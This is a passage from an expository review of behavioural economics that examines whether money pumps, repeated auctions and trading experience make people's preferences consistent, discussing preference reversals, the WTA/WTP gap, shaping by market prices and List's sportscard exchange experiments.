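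A victim might also rethink the reasons behind the choices. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a dean can appoint a professor to any of three posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the more prestigious post when it pays only $500 less, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each switch, and after three switches the professor is back at his first offer and $60 poorer.

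If the professor decides that prestige should always win, he has to change only one of his choices, the one between the full and the assistant post. If he decides that salary should always win, he has to change the other two. For any cycle among three options, three of the six possible orderings require one reversal and the other three require two. The professor could therefore arrive at any ordering. Losing $60 gives him no reason to favour prestige over pay, but if he already cared more about prestige, the loss may prompt him to realise it, which would be a discovery in Plott's sense.

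### Experiments that pump people for money

Experimenters have mostly run money pumps on preference reversal, in which someone chooses the P bet but puts a higher price on the $ bet. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early studies. In one, from 1985, Berg and colleagues had people choose between six pairs of bets and price all twelve. For some participants, the experimenter then traded against every reversal. Suppose a woman chose the P bet over the $ bet, but priced the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. The experimenter sold her the $ bet for $5, gave her the P bet in exchange for it, and bought the P bet back for $3. She lost $2 of the $7 she had started with. Everyone then repeated all the tasks.

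| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average gap between the two prices in a reversal, first run | Average gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third among the people the experimenter had money-pumped, and by about a ninth among the others. Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. The figures support this, but not very strongly. The pumped group began with more reversals and ended with almost the same number as the other group, so part of its larger fall may have occurred only because it started unusually high. The price gaps also narrowed in both groups. The people who had lost money to the pump still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

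Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, got a much larger effect from a simpler design. According to Braga's account, 83 people each saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred and named a "fair" price for each. They knew they would have to go through with any trade that matched their answers. If their prices agreed with their choice, they moved on to the next pair. Otherwise the experimenters pumped them once, for real money, and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers agreed. Nobody played the bets, so participants could not learn from the outcomes.

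On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they went through an average of 1.7 rounds of losses before their answers agreed. The experimenters did not let them move on until then, so it is unsurprising that they became consistent on this pair. Their choices on the new bets are better evidence of learning. Only 5 of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third.

Several differences might explain why Chu and Chu eliminated reversals while Berg and colleagues only reduced them. Chu and Chu's participants gave their choice and both prices together and lost money straight afterwards, so they could easily see which answers had clashed. Berg's participants answered eighteen questions before the experimenter made any trades. Chu and Chu's participants could also avoid reversals simply by naming a higher price for whichever bet they had just chosen, without reconsidering what either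 bet was worth to them. Their answers would then be consistent, but their prices might differ from those they would give for the same bets a week later if they weren't also choosing between them.

### Which valuations moved

People can remove a preference reversal by changing their choice or their prices. The woman from the first section chose a P bet with a 99 per cent chance of $4, but priced it at $3.80 and the $ bet at $6. She could switch to choosing the $ bet. If she sticks with the P bet, she should price it at least as high as the $ bet. But it would be absurd to ask more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, so she has to lower her price for the $ bet by at least $2.

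Later experiments found that this price did fall. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) used money pumps to exploit people's preference reversals, then gave them hypothetical bets whose prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People's answers became more consistent even though they could not lose money by answering these bets inconsistently. Loomes and colleagues report that the learning mainly reduced valuations of the $ bet.

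This seems to favour Plott's view. If people learned mainly by cutting their prices for $ bets, they were correcting the answers that Tversky and colleagues had identified as the main source of reversals. Tom could not tell from his loss which of his three choices to change, but people here seem to have changed the same answer.

However, they may have agreed for another reason. In these pumps, the victim typically buys the $ bet at the high price she put on it and sells the P bet at the low price she put on that. Someone who has just paid $6 for a bet and ended up with $3.80 may simply decide to name lower prices for long shots. In line with this explanation, Cherry and Shogren (2007) found in *Rationality Crossovers* that after a money pump on preference reversals, people tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes even outside the preference-reversal tasks, where there was no paired choice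 to be consistent with.

People may have realised that they generally overrate long shots, in which case the lower prices were also a correction. Or the loss may have made them wary of gambling. An experimenter could tell these apart by pumping people over fruit or mugs and then asking what they would pay for a long shot. They would learn nothing about long shots from losing money on mugs, so if they still offered less, wariness would be the better explanation.

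Cherry and Shogren also found the same effects when participants lost no money and only heard about money pumps through hypothetical examples. This helps economists who want to design better surveys, since explaining a money pump is cheaper and kinder than running one. However, it gives less support to the view that markets make people consistent by punishing their mistakes. If an explanation works without a loss, then part of what people learned from the real pumps may have been that their choices and prices ought to agree, which shops do not teach their customers. Participants who hear this from an experimenter may also try to give the answers that the experimenter wants.

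### Exploitation outside the laboratory

Loomes and colleagues accept that these experiments may be important for surveys, but doubt that they explain much about behaviour in real markets. People understandably change their answers when those answers lead to an unmistakable loss minutes later. In ordinary life, they argue, such transparent pumping usually occurs only in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves from those more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by e-mail, than by having consistent preferences.

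Professional traders exploit inconsistent prices. If wheat is cheaper in one city than in another, a dealer can buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the prices are close. The dealer can profit from this difference between markets without knowing whether any one customer's preferences are consistent. Loomes and colleagues point out that ordinary consumers experience the results of such trading only indirectly. A customer whose choices among three kinds of bread form a cycle sees three prices, which may reflect arbitrage, but no trader offers to swap one of her loaves for another.

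If money pumps are this rare, few people get the kind of feedback that Chu and Chu's participants got. Simple rules for refusing trades make that feedback even rarer. If Tom loses 60 cents and never deals with fruit traders again, he keeps his cyclic preferences and avoids the losses that might have changed them.

### Staying inconsistent without losing money

Tom does not even have to give up trading to avoid being exploited. Suppose he keeps all three of his choices but never swaps a piece of fruit more than once before eating it. If he has an apple, he will pay 20 cents for a pear and then turn down the orange. To end up with an apple again after one swap, he would have to pay to trade one apple for another, which he would refuse. Nobody can pump money out of him, but anyone who offers him two fruits at a time will still see that his choices form a cycle.

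Tom's rule makes him pass up some swaps he would like. The economists Cubitt and Sugden (2001) prove a stronger result in *On money pumps*. They define invulnerability to money pumps precisely and add a requirement of "maximal opportunism", which, as its name suggests, concerns taking advantage of opportunities. They show that someone's behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions to derive a preference ordering from maximal opportunism.

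This is a serious problem for the idea that exploitation drives people towards an ordering. Plott's hypothesis requires people to keep changing their behaviour until their choices are consistent. If money pumps drive these changes, people can stop as soon as nobody can pump them. A persistent exploiter would eventually run out of profitable trades, but Cubitt and Sugden show that people who can no longer be pumped may still have choices that don't fit a ranking.

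### Money pumps and foresight

Many philosophers instead use money pumps to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. They do not claim that people with such preferences will lose money in practice. Gustafsson's test is whether an otherwise rational person with such preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance exactly what offers were coming. The test requires this knowledge because a rational person could also lose money to someone better informed.

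The standard pump fails this test. If Tom knows which offers are coming, he can reason backwards from the last one. He can predict that if he ever holds the orange, he will pay to swap it for an apple. Taking the orange would therefore leave him with an apple and less money, and he would rather have the pear. So he swaps his apple for the pear and stops. He avoids being exploited even though his preferences still form a cycle.

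Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore designed the Upfront Money Pump, in which Tom again starts with an apple. The trader first asks him to pay a small fee to keep the apple. If he refuses, the trader offers to swap it for an orange, and if he refuses that too, for a pear. The offers end once he accepts one. Tom knows that he would accept the pear, since he prefers it to the apple. Refusing the orange would therefore leave him with a pear, and he prefers the orange, so he would accept it. This means that if he refuses to pay the fee, he will end up with an orange. He prefers the apple to the orange even after paying the fee, so he pays.

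The table compares this Tom with one who considers each offer by itself. It includes an older pump, from Rabinowicz, in which the trader repeats any offer that Tom turns down. For simplicity, Tom pays only when he trades back to the apple.

| Pump | Tom considers each offer by itself | Tom predicts his own later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: pear, then orange, then apple with a fee; a refusal ends the offers | Pays and has an apple | Takes the pear and stops |
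| Repeated offers: the same, but the trader repeats refused offers, up to three offers in all | Pays and has an apple | Pays and has an apple |
| Upfront: a fee for nothing, then orange, then pear; an acceptance ends the offers | Refuses twice, then takes the pear | Pays at once and keeps the apple |

If Tom plans ahead, he avoids the standard pump but loses money to the upfront one. He loses money to the version with repeated offers whether or not he plans ahead, but philosophers have disputed the reasoning behind that version. It assumes that Tom would still trust himself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which he might have good reason to doubt. The upfront version needs a weaker assumption, because the choice that backward reasoning recommends at each step also ends the offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that, if Tom would always pay one more cent to get the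 fruit he prefers, a long enough series of offers can cost him over a million dollars.

This seems to conflict with Cubitt and Sugden's result, but both can be right if they allow different kinds of behaviour. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open. Tom's one-swap rule violates this assumption, because whether he accepts an orange for his pear depends on whether he got the pear by swapping. Gustafsson defends the assumption against the view that sticking to a plan is a rational way to avoid money pumps. A reader who finds Tom's rule sensible has a reason to reject Gustafsson's assumption.

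Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument is about what preferences a rational person may have, not about what people learn. Loomes and colleagues object that money pumps are rare, but the argument needs only one possible case. It does not support the claim that losses will make Tom consistent, because it holds his preferences fixed, whereas learning requires them to change. It also rules out Tom's cycle without favouring any of the orderings that could replace it.

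The upfront pump would also be a poor way to teach anyone. Tom knows every offer in advance, predicts each of his own choices correctly, and pays the fee because he would otherwise end up with an orange. Gustafsson agrees that this choice seems rational given Tom's preferences, and blames the cycle itself. Tom might work that out by thinking about his situation, but he could do so before paying, so the loss teaches him nothing more. In the standard pump, Tom doesn't see the loss coming, which makes the argument weaker but makes him more likely to learn from the loss. Berg's participants did not know about the money pump beforehand either.

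Someone with cyclic preferences can miss out on a gain without paying anyone. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes a series of offers in which Tom could trade his apple for an orange, the orange for a pear, and the pear for an apple plus a small cash bonus. He would turn down the last trade because he prefers the pear to the apple and the bonus. The second trade would therefore leave him with the pear, and he prefers the orange, so he would turn that down too. He also prefers his apple to the orange, so he never starts trading. He loses no money, but he misses the bonus he would have received by making all three trades.

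## Learning from prices in repeated markets

People with cyclic preferences can keep them by avoiding traders who would exploit them, but they cannot avoid prices. Many economists expect feedback from repeated buying and selling to correct people's valuations even if nobody sets out to exploit them. Loomes and colleagues consider "market discipline" the most credible way this could happen, with people correcting a bid or ask after it leads to a costly trade or a missed gain.

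### Which mistakes cost something

Experimenters mostly study market discipline with Vickrey auctions. In a kth-price buying auction of this type, everyone submits a bid, and the k − 1 highest bidders each buy one unit at the k-th highest bid. In a third-price auction, for example, the two highest bidders each buy one unit and pay the third-highest bid.

Buyers never pay their own bid, so nobody can get a bargain by bidding low. The best policy is to bid exactly what the good is worth. Let bᵢ be person i's bid, vᵢ the good's value to that person and p the price. A wrong bid leads to a result the person has reason to regret in only two cases:

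- bᵢ > p > vᵢ: the person bid too much, bought the good and lost p − vᵢ.
- vᵢ > p ≥ bᵢ: the person bid too little, went without and missed a gain of vᵢ − p.

A wrong bid harms the bidder only if the market price falls between her bid and the value she places on the good. If the market price of a mug is £7, someone who values it at £10 but bids £12 will buy it for £7, just as she would have if she had bid £10.

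Suppose five people value a mug at £10, £8, £6, £4 and £2, and bid £12, £7, £5, £9 and £1. The third-highest bid is £7, so the people who bid £12 and £9 buy at that price.

| Value | First bid | Result at a price of £7 | Second bid | Third bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £12 | Buys and gains £3 | £12 | £12 |
| £8 | £7 | Misses a gain of £1 | £8 | £8 |
| £6 | £5 | Goes without, no regret | £5 | £6 |
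| £4 | £9 | Buys and loses £3 | £4 | £4 |
| £2 | £1 | Goes without, no regret | £1 | £1 |
| **Price** | **£7** | | **£5** | **£6** |

All five first bids are wrong, but only the people who value a mug at £8 and £4 have reason to regret theirs. If they now bid their true values, the price falls to £5. The woman who values a mug at £6 sees that mugs are selling for £5 and she has none, so she raises her bid to £6. She could not have bought one at £5, because two people had bid more than £6, but she doesn't know this, because she learns only the price and that she didn't get a mug. The price rises to £6, and nothing in the auction will correct the two bids that are still wrong, £12 and £1.

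The price stops moving when every buyer values the good at the price or more and everyone else values it at the price or less. (The 2007 working paper by Loomes and colleagues prints the second condition with the inequality reversed.) In this example, the price must therefore stop between £6 and £8, but exactly where depends on how people correct their mistakes. If the man who overpaid had cut his bid from £9 to only £6.50, the price would have stopped at £6.50. He would have had no reason to cut further, even though the mug was worth only £4 to him. Market discipline therefore leaves some room for path-dependence, though not much if many people with similar values are bidding.

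Loomes and colleagues conclude that market discipline should make inconsistencies less common among individual traders but not eliminate them, since some wrong bids never cause a loss. Inconsistencies in market prices, however, should disappear with enough rounds.

This assumes that the man who paid £7 can tell that the mug is worth only £4 to him. The auction shows him the price he paid, but not that he lost £3. If he had known what the mug was worth to him, he would hardly have bid £9. Defenders of market discipline therefore have to make a plausible assumption about psychology, which is that people find it easier to judge whether they are glad to have paid a particular price than to name the most they would pay.

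### How shaping resembles market discipline

People may also change their bids simply because they have seen a price. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden call this "shaping". They suggest that people who have only a vague idea of what something is worth to them use its market price as a cue, even if that price tells them nothing relevant. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, gives a simple formula:

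next bid = last bid + θ × (last price − last bid)

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between a person's bid and the last price that the person closes each round. If θ is one half and the last price was £7, the five first bids of £12, £7, £5, £9 and £1 become £9.50, £7, £6, £8 and £4.

The man who paid £7 for a mug worth £4 to him lowers his bid under either mechanism, so an observer could not tell which one caused the change. Except for the person whose own bid sets the price, people make costly mistakes only when the price lies between their bid and their value. Correcting such a mistake therefore always moves the bid toward the price.

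Shaping moves the £12 and £1 bids towards £7, while market discipline does not change them. The price stays at £7 under shaping because bids that move only part of the way towards the price do not cross it, so the third-highest bid stays the same. After enough rounds, everyone would bid about £7, including the person who values a mug at only £2.

### Gaps that shrink without learning

Shaping can shrink the WTA/WTP gap even if people learn nothing about what they want. Many experiments on the gap used second-price auctions, in which one person buys at the second-highest bid or one person sells at the second-lowest ask. Suppose five people bid £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 for a mug, while five others, who already have mugs, ask £4, £5, £6, £7 and £8. The median bid is £3 and the median ask is £6, but the buying price is £4 and the selling price is £5. If everyone moves halfway towards the price in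 their own auction, the median bid rises to £3.50 and the median ask falls to £5.50. The gap shrinks from £3 to £2 only because buyers saw a price above their median bid and sellers saw one below their median ask.

In *The Endowment Effect and Repeated Market Trials*, Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) ran auctions for mugs with ten people and varied which bid or ask set the price. In second-price auctions, bids rose and asks fell over the rounds, as in earlier studies. In ninth-price auctions, where the price was below most bids or above most asks, bids fell and asks rose. The gap between bids and asks thus shrank under one rule and grew under the other, which should not have happened if practice had been revealing what the mugs were worth to people.

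Shaping can also reduce preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated second-price selling auctions. Reversals became less lopsided and, to a smaller extent, less common. However, people's asking prices also followed the prices they had seen. Loomes and colleagues point out that this would affect the $ bet more than the P bet. Few people would ask more for a P bet than its small prize, so asking prices for it are already close together, while those for a $ bet vary widely and have further to fall. When people lower their asking prices for the $ bet after seeing low prices, some reversals disappear even if nobody has noticed an inconsistency.

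Shaping is sometimes weaker. List and Shogren (1999), in *Price Information and Bidding Behavior in Repeated Second-Price Auctions*, studied auctions for sandwiches that carried different risks of food poisoning. Past prices had a small effect on bids, which disappeared when people had fuller information about the sandwiches. People may rely on prices mainly when they have little other information.

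### An experiment with median prices

Loomes and colleagues (2010) controlled for shaping in two ways. They used median-price auctions, in which the middle bid or ask sets the price, so that shaping would pull about as many valuations up as down. They also tracked the market price. Shaping draws the other bids towards the median without moving the median, so a change in the price must have another cause.

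The experiment divided 175 students into 33 markets of five or seven people. The P bet offered an 81 per cent chance of £4, and the $ bet a 19 per cent chance of £18, which made them worth £3.24 and £3.42 on average. Every market held a buying auction and a selling auction for each bet, with six rounds in each auction. After each round, the students learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose once between the two bets. One randomly selected decision then counted for real.

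In the table, "predicted" reversals are those of people who chose the P bet.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ask minus average bid, $ bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average ask minus average bid, P bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| The same gap for the median traders, $ bet | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| The same gap for the median traders, P bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Reversals with selling prices, predicted : opposite | 49 : 10 | 42 : 19 |
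| Reversals with buying prices, predicted : opposite | 39 : 10 | 41 : 12 |

Much as market discipline predicts, the WTA/WTP gap shrank among the students as a whole, and for the median traders, who set the prices, the remaining gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the change came from sellers. The median traders' average valuation of the $ bet fell from £5.40 to £3.83 in the selling auctions, but only from £3.75 to £3.64 in the buying auctions. However, the difference between a student's ask and bid varied about as much across students as before, which suggests that their valuations were still imprecise.

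Preference reversals did not become less common. With selling prices, they became less lopsided, but the total rose slightly, from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the total rose from 49 to 53.

Market discipline should have had the strongest effect on people whose valuations were close to the market price. Loomes and colleagues therefore looked separately at those within 50p of the price for both bets. Among sellers in this group, 38 per cent reversed in both the first round (16 of 42) and the last (22 of 58). Among buyers, 27 per cent reversed in the first round and 26 per cent in the last.

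The drop in predicted reversals with selling prices may be a side effect of the shrinking gap between selling and buying prices. In the selling auctions, the median traders valued the $ bet at 1.62 times the P bet in the first round and 1.27 times in the last. In the buying auctions, the ratio was 1.27 in both rounds. Sellers stopped asking an extra premium for the $ bet, but this only brought them into line with buyers, who had been reversing from the first round.

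The students practised pricing the bets but chose between them only once. Practice at choosing would have removed some of the predicted reversals if it had led more people to pick the $ bet. But Loomes and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became more cautious over a long series of choices. In another experiment, 89 people made the same choice between a P bet and a $ bet three times, and 61 chose the P bet the first time, 68 the second and 64 the third.

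The 2003 paper by Loomes and colleagues covers other auctions from the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence that the gap shrinks. The gap shrank in those auctions too, and there was direct evidence of shaping.

### Why the gap might shrink while reversals persist

Loomes and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two anomalies have different causes. Sellers may ask too much because they treat the auction like haggling, and they can learn from missed sales that this does not work. Loss aversion may also raise their asks, but it could fade once they get used to planning trades at various prices.

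Preference reversals seem to arise instead from the way people work out a price. Someone who starts from the $ bet's prize and adjusts down, as Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested people do, may price the bet too high even if she understands the auction perfectly. If other people do the same, the market price will also be high, and she won't learn from the price or the trade that she would rather have the P bet.

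Lindsay's *Adaptive loss aversion and market experience* offers another account of how trading could affect the gap. In its model, people become less averse to losses when things turn out better than they expected, and more averse when things turn out worse. A trader whose first trades go worse than expected could therefore become more reluctant to trade, which would widen the gap.

### When more experience creates a new inconsistency

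Longer practice does not necessarily remove preference reversals. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two experiments with repeated auctions. They found little evidence that people moved their bids towards past prices, but strong evidence that people lowered them after bad outcomes. The usual reversal disappeared with "just enough" experience, but with more experience people began to show the opposite reversal.

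A simple rule shows how this could happen. Suppose two men both price a $ bet at £6 and a P bet at £3. The first would choose the $ bet, so he is consistent, but the second would choose the P bet, so he is not. Each takes 50p off his price for the $ bet whenever it disappoints him. After seven disappointments, both price it at £2.50, below the P bet, so the second man is now consistent and the first is not.

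In a large group of such people, predicted reversals would become rarer while opposite ones became more common. If an experimenter stopped the auctions when the two kinds were equally common, people would still be lowering their prices, but the market might seem to have corrected the usual imbalance. Testing whether prices keep falling requires continuing the auctions past that point.

### Similar markets that drift apart

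Shaping should also make similar groups drift apart, since each group sees its own prices. Tufano tested this with 200 students in 32 median-price markets. After tasting a sample, the students stated how much money they would need to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. In each of six rounds, those who had asked for less than the market price drank the mixture and earned that price.

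Tufano assigned the students to markets at random. He also tried to influence their first asks with arbitrary prices, but this had no significant effect, so the markets started alike. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in asks, about what we would expect from chance. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57 per cent. Asks had become more alike within each market, but the markets had settled at different levels.

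This is hard to explain as people discovering what they already wanted. If practice removed random errors, asks within a market might become less spread out, but there would be no reason for asks to diverge between randomly formed groups.

However, the experimenters ranked everyone's asks on a blackboard after each round, so the students may have been copying one another rather than following the price. Tufano also estimates θ at 0.77, meaning that people moved their asks about three-quarters of the way to the last price each round. This estimate is probably too high, because someone who accidentally asks for an unusually large amount will tend to ask for less next time, whatever the price was.

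### Turning market discipline off and on

*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) tested whether market discipline could undo shaping. In the experiment, 204 people sold lotteries in median-price auctions of eight rounds each. Nobody played out a lottery until the end of the session.

One part of the experiment used a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of £50 and a 95 per cent chance of £1. Before trading, people predicted the price it would sell for in another group by choosing a range from a list and then naming a figure. One list began with "£20 or more" and worked down, while the other began with £1 to £2 and worked up. The average prediction was £12.11 with the first list and £6.72 with the second.

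These predictions affected market prices. In the first round, the average price was £10.19 in the high-list groups and £6.90 in the low-list groups. After eight rounds the averages were £6.33 and £4.38, so trading had removed about two-fifths of the difference. Isoni and colleagues estimated that prices would eventually settle at £6.35 in the high-list groups and £4.75 in the low-list groups. The difference between these estimates was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is weak evidence that the effect would be permanent.

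The other part of the experiment was designed to observe shaping without market discipline. Some people owned a poor lottery, with an 80 per cent chance of £2 and a 20 per cent chance of £9. Others owned a good one, with a 20 per cent chance of £7 and an 80 per cent chance of £14. The experimenters put both kinds of owner in the same market, along with one person whose lottery paid either £7 or £9. Nobody could ask for less than their own lottery's smaller prize or more than its larger one. Each kind of owner made up less than half the market, so the median ask always fell between £7 and £9.

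At these prices, people with the poor lottery nearly always sold it for much more than it was worth, and people with the good lottery nearly always kept it. Very few made costly mistakes, so market discipline gave them almost no reason to change their asks. Even so, the average ask for the poor lottery rose from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In control markets where everyone owned the poor lottery, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83. The average ask for the good lottery fell from £10.91 to about £10, but it barely changed in its control markets.

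The experimenters then introduced market discipline by regrouping people so that everyone in a market had the same lottery. The table compares average prices in the new markets with those in the control markets.

| | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lottery, after seeing high prices | £5.53 | £4.42 |
| Poor lottery, control | £4.15 | £3.68 |
| Good lottery, after seeing low prices | £10.55 | £10.33 |
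| Good lottery, control | £11.46 | £10.93 |

The difference shrank from £1.38 to £0.74 for the poor lottery and from £0.91 to £0.60 for the good one. Both remaining differences were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. Some people also kept following the price when they had no costly mistake to correct. Those who sold the poor lottery raised their asks more than twice as often as they lowered them, although most were probably asking too much already.

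People seem to have had some idea of what the lotteries were worth to them. After the experimenters told them that they had joined a new group, but before they saw any new prices, owners of the poor lottery lowered their asking prices and owners of the good lottery raised theirs.

Isoni and colleagues suggest that people know the value of a lottery only to within a range. Suppose a woman is sure that a lottery is worth between £3.50 and £5 to her. If she sells it for £3, or keeps it when she could have had £6, she has clearly made a mistake. But if she sells it for £4.50, she cannot tell whether she should have. Market discipline can push prices back into the range but has no effect within it. Where the price ends up in that range can depend on the prices people happened to see earlier.

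### What a defender can still claim

Some evidence supports the market discipline hypothesis, which predicted that the WTA/WTP gap would disappear from market prices. The gap nearly disappeared in the median-price experiment, which was designed to rule out shaping. In a field study of a sportscard market, the gap was smallest among the most experienced traders. When Isoni and colleagues introduced market discipline, it also seems to have reduced the effects of shaping. Shaping may not be universal, since Braga and colleagues found little of it.

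The defender might add that following prices is often sensible, but this does not help the discovered preference hypothesis. A woman who sees mugs selling for £7 learns what she would have to pay for one elsewhere and roughly what she could resell hers for. Isoni and colleagues ruled out these reasons for following prices by using lotteries that existed only in the laboratory, so their results do not show that shoppers who follow prices are making a mistake. But if she bids £7 because she could resell the mug for that amount, we cannot tell from her bid how much she would enjoy using it.

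The disappearance of a gap also doesn't show that people had an underlying preference. Someone who copies the market price has no gap either, but he will value a mug at about what mugs cost in the town where he learned to trade, whether that was £4 or £9.

The defender can still claim that markets keep prices within the range people find reasonable. The wider that range is, the less this helps predict the final price. The range is narrow for an even chance of £7 or £9, since any reasonable price lies between those amounts. But the lottery with a 5 per cent chance of £50 pays £3.45 on average, and after eight rounds its price still differed by almost £2 between groups that had started with different lists.

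## Experienced traders and the reluctance to sell

Baseball card dealers buy and sell for years with their own money, whereas students in laboratory auctions get an hour or two of practice. If practice makes people consistent, these dealers should make consistent choices. Economists who study such traders often offer them a swap instead of asking them to name a price.

### The exchange test

In an exchange test, the experimenter gives each person one of two goods at random, such as a mug or a chocolate bar, and then offers to swap it for the other. About half should accept, however popular either good is. Let m be the share of people who prefer the mug. Of those who received a mug, a share 1 − m would rather have the chocolate and should swap. Of those who received chocolate, a share m should swap. If the groups are the same size, the overall trading rate is

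½(1 − m) + ½m = ½.

In Knetsch's classroom experiment, only about a tenth of each group swapped. Economists call this reluctance to give up what one has the endowment effect. It is closely related to the WTA/WTP gap, but the exchange test avoids some problems with prices. Participants don't have to name a figure, so they can't haggle or misunderstand an auction. Both groups also choose between the same two outcomes, so neither is richer.

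The prediction that half the participants will trade assumes that everyone prefers one of the goods. People with no preference may not bother to trade, and if a share i of the group does this, the trading rate falls to (1 − i)/2. A rate of 40 per cent could therefore be explained by one person in five being indifferent. But indifference would explain Knetsch's result only if almost 80 per cent of his participants had no preference.

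The test can detect inconsistency in a group but not in an individual, since a woman who keeps her mug may simply like mugs. A group could also pass without having any preferences, because half would swap if everyone decided by tossing a coin. A trading rate of one half is therefore evidence that what people start with no longer affects what they end up with, but not that each person ranks the goods.

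### Collectors and dealers

In a 2003 study, the economist John List ran exchange tests at a sportscard show. People filled in a short survey, received one of two pieces of sports memorabilia as payment, and could then swap it for the other.

| Group | People | Share who swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 74 | 45% |
| Collectors who made at least six trades a month | 30 | 47% |
| Collectors who traded less often | 44 | 7% |

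About half of the dealers and active collectors traded the item they were given, while the occasional collectors mostly kept theirs, as Knetsch's students had. List found a similar pattern among pin traders at Walt Disney World.

A dealer might swap readily because he knows what memorabilia is worth. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, tested whether experience had a broader effect by offering sportscard traders mugs and chocolate bars. Some started with a mug and some with chocolate, while others started with neither and chose one, or started with both and gave one back. What the inexperienced traders started with strongly affected what they took home, but it made little difference to the most experienced. Years of dealing in baseball cards would not have taught them whether they preferred mugs to chocolate, so what they had learned was more general than a ranking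 of particular goods.

In *Substitutability, Experience, and the Value Disparity*, List (2002) also studied prices by asking people at a sportscard market to buy or sell ticket stubs from a famous baseball game. The gap between asking and buying prices was much smaller among experienced traders. In the published figures, they asked about $17 less than inexperienced traders but bid only $2 to $4 more. Most of the difference was on the selling side, as in the median-price auctions of Loomes and colleagues.

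Economists can check whether the remaining gap is small enough for ordinary preferences to explain. Suppose a man would pay at most $20 for a stub but would not sell his own for less than $40. If he sells it for exactly $40, he is as well off as before, so he should be willing to pay the whole $40 to get it back. Having an extra $40 has therefore raised the most he would pay from $20 to $40, which means that he would spend 50 cents of every extra dollar on one ticket stub. In general, this share is approximately

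1 − WTP/WTA.

A share of one half is hard to believe for a ticket stub. If he would pay $20 for the stub and sell it for $22, the share would be about 9 cents per dollar, which is easier to believe. List found that the gaps between experienced traders' buying and selling prices implied more reasonable effects of income than the gaps of inexperienced traders.

These comparisons do not show that trading changed anyone, because the traders chose how much to trade. Imagined newcomers can illustrate the problem. One in five feels no attachment to what he owns, and the other four would never swap. Half of the unattached newcomers accept any given swap, so newcomers trade at a rate of 10 per cent overall. If the attached ones find card shows unpleasant and stop coming, the remaining veterans trade at 50 per cent. This difference is close to the one List found in 2003, and it arises without anyone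 learning anything.

In his early studies, List tried to separate learning from selection statistically, but he later acknowledged that the results depended on his modelling assumptions. Separating the two convincingly required someone other than the traders to decide who gained experience.

### Assigning experience at random

*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011) reports such an experiment. In September 2007, List recruited 60 people at a sportscard show near Chicago who normally made no trades in a month. Each took an exchange test. He then gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, chosen to appeal to local dealers. For every trade they made over the following months, they also got a ticket in a lottery with a $500 prize. The other half received no gifts and no tickets for trading. List brought both groups back in December and February for exchange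 tests with new goods, and gave the first group another set of cards in December.

| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10% (3 of 30) | 34% (10 of 29) | 55% (16 of 29) |
| Not encouraged | 13% (4 of 30) | 11% (3 of 28) | 21% (6 of 29) |

Selection into the market cannot easily explain this result, because the groups started alike and List, not the participants, decided who would receive the encouragement. In his earlier work with a co-author, which used similar recruiting, too many participants failed to return. This time he entered people who attended every session in another $500 draw with 20 winners, and only two of the 60 dropped out completely.

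The size of the effect is much less certain. The groups differed by about 34 percentage points in February, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 58 points. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats participants as independent. List switched between the two conditions at the top of each hour instead of assigning each person at random, so friends who arrived together would usually have joined the same group.

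List suggests that the encouraged group may have swapped to please him. He had rewarded them for trading since September, and they may have thought he wanted them to trade in February too. He says they traded too much, which would fit this explanation, but 16 of 29 swapped, which is barely more than half and could easily be chance.

The experiment also changed several things at once. People in the encouraged group received new possessions, met dealers, practised bargaining and earned tickets for trading. Together, these changes probably made them more willing to swap, but the comparison doesn't show which ones mattered. The result applies most directly to people who will sign a promise to return for further experiments, since List excluded anyone who wouldn't.

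List has suggested using such results to correct surveys. He takes the $17 by which experienced traders' asks were lower and about $3 by which their bids were higher, and estimates an inexperienced person's "true valuation" as

(17 × WTP + 3 × WTA)/20.

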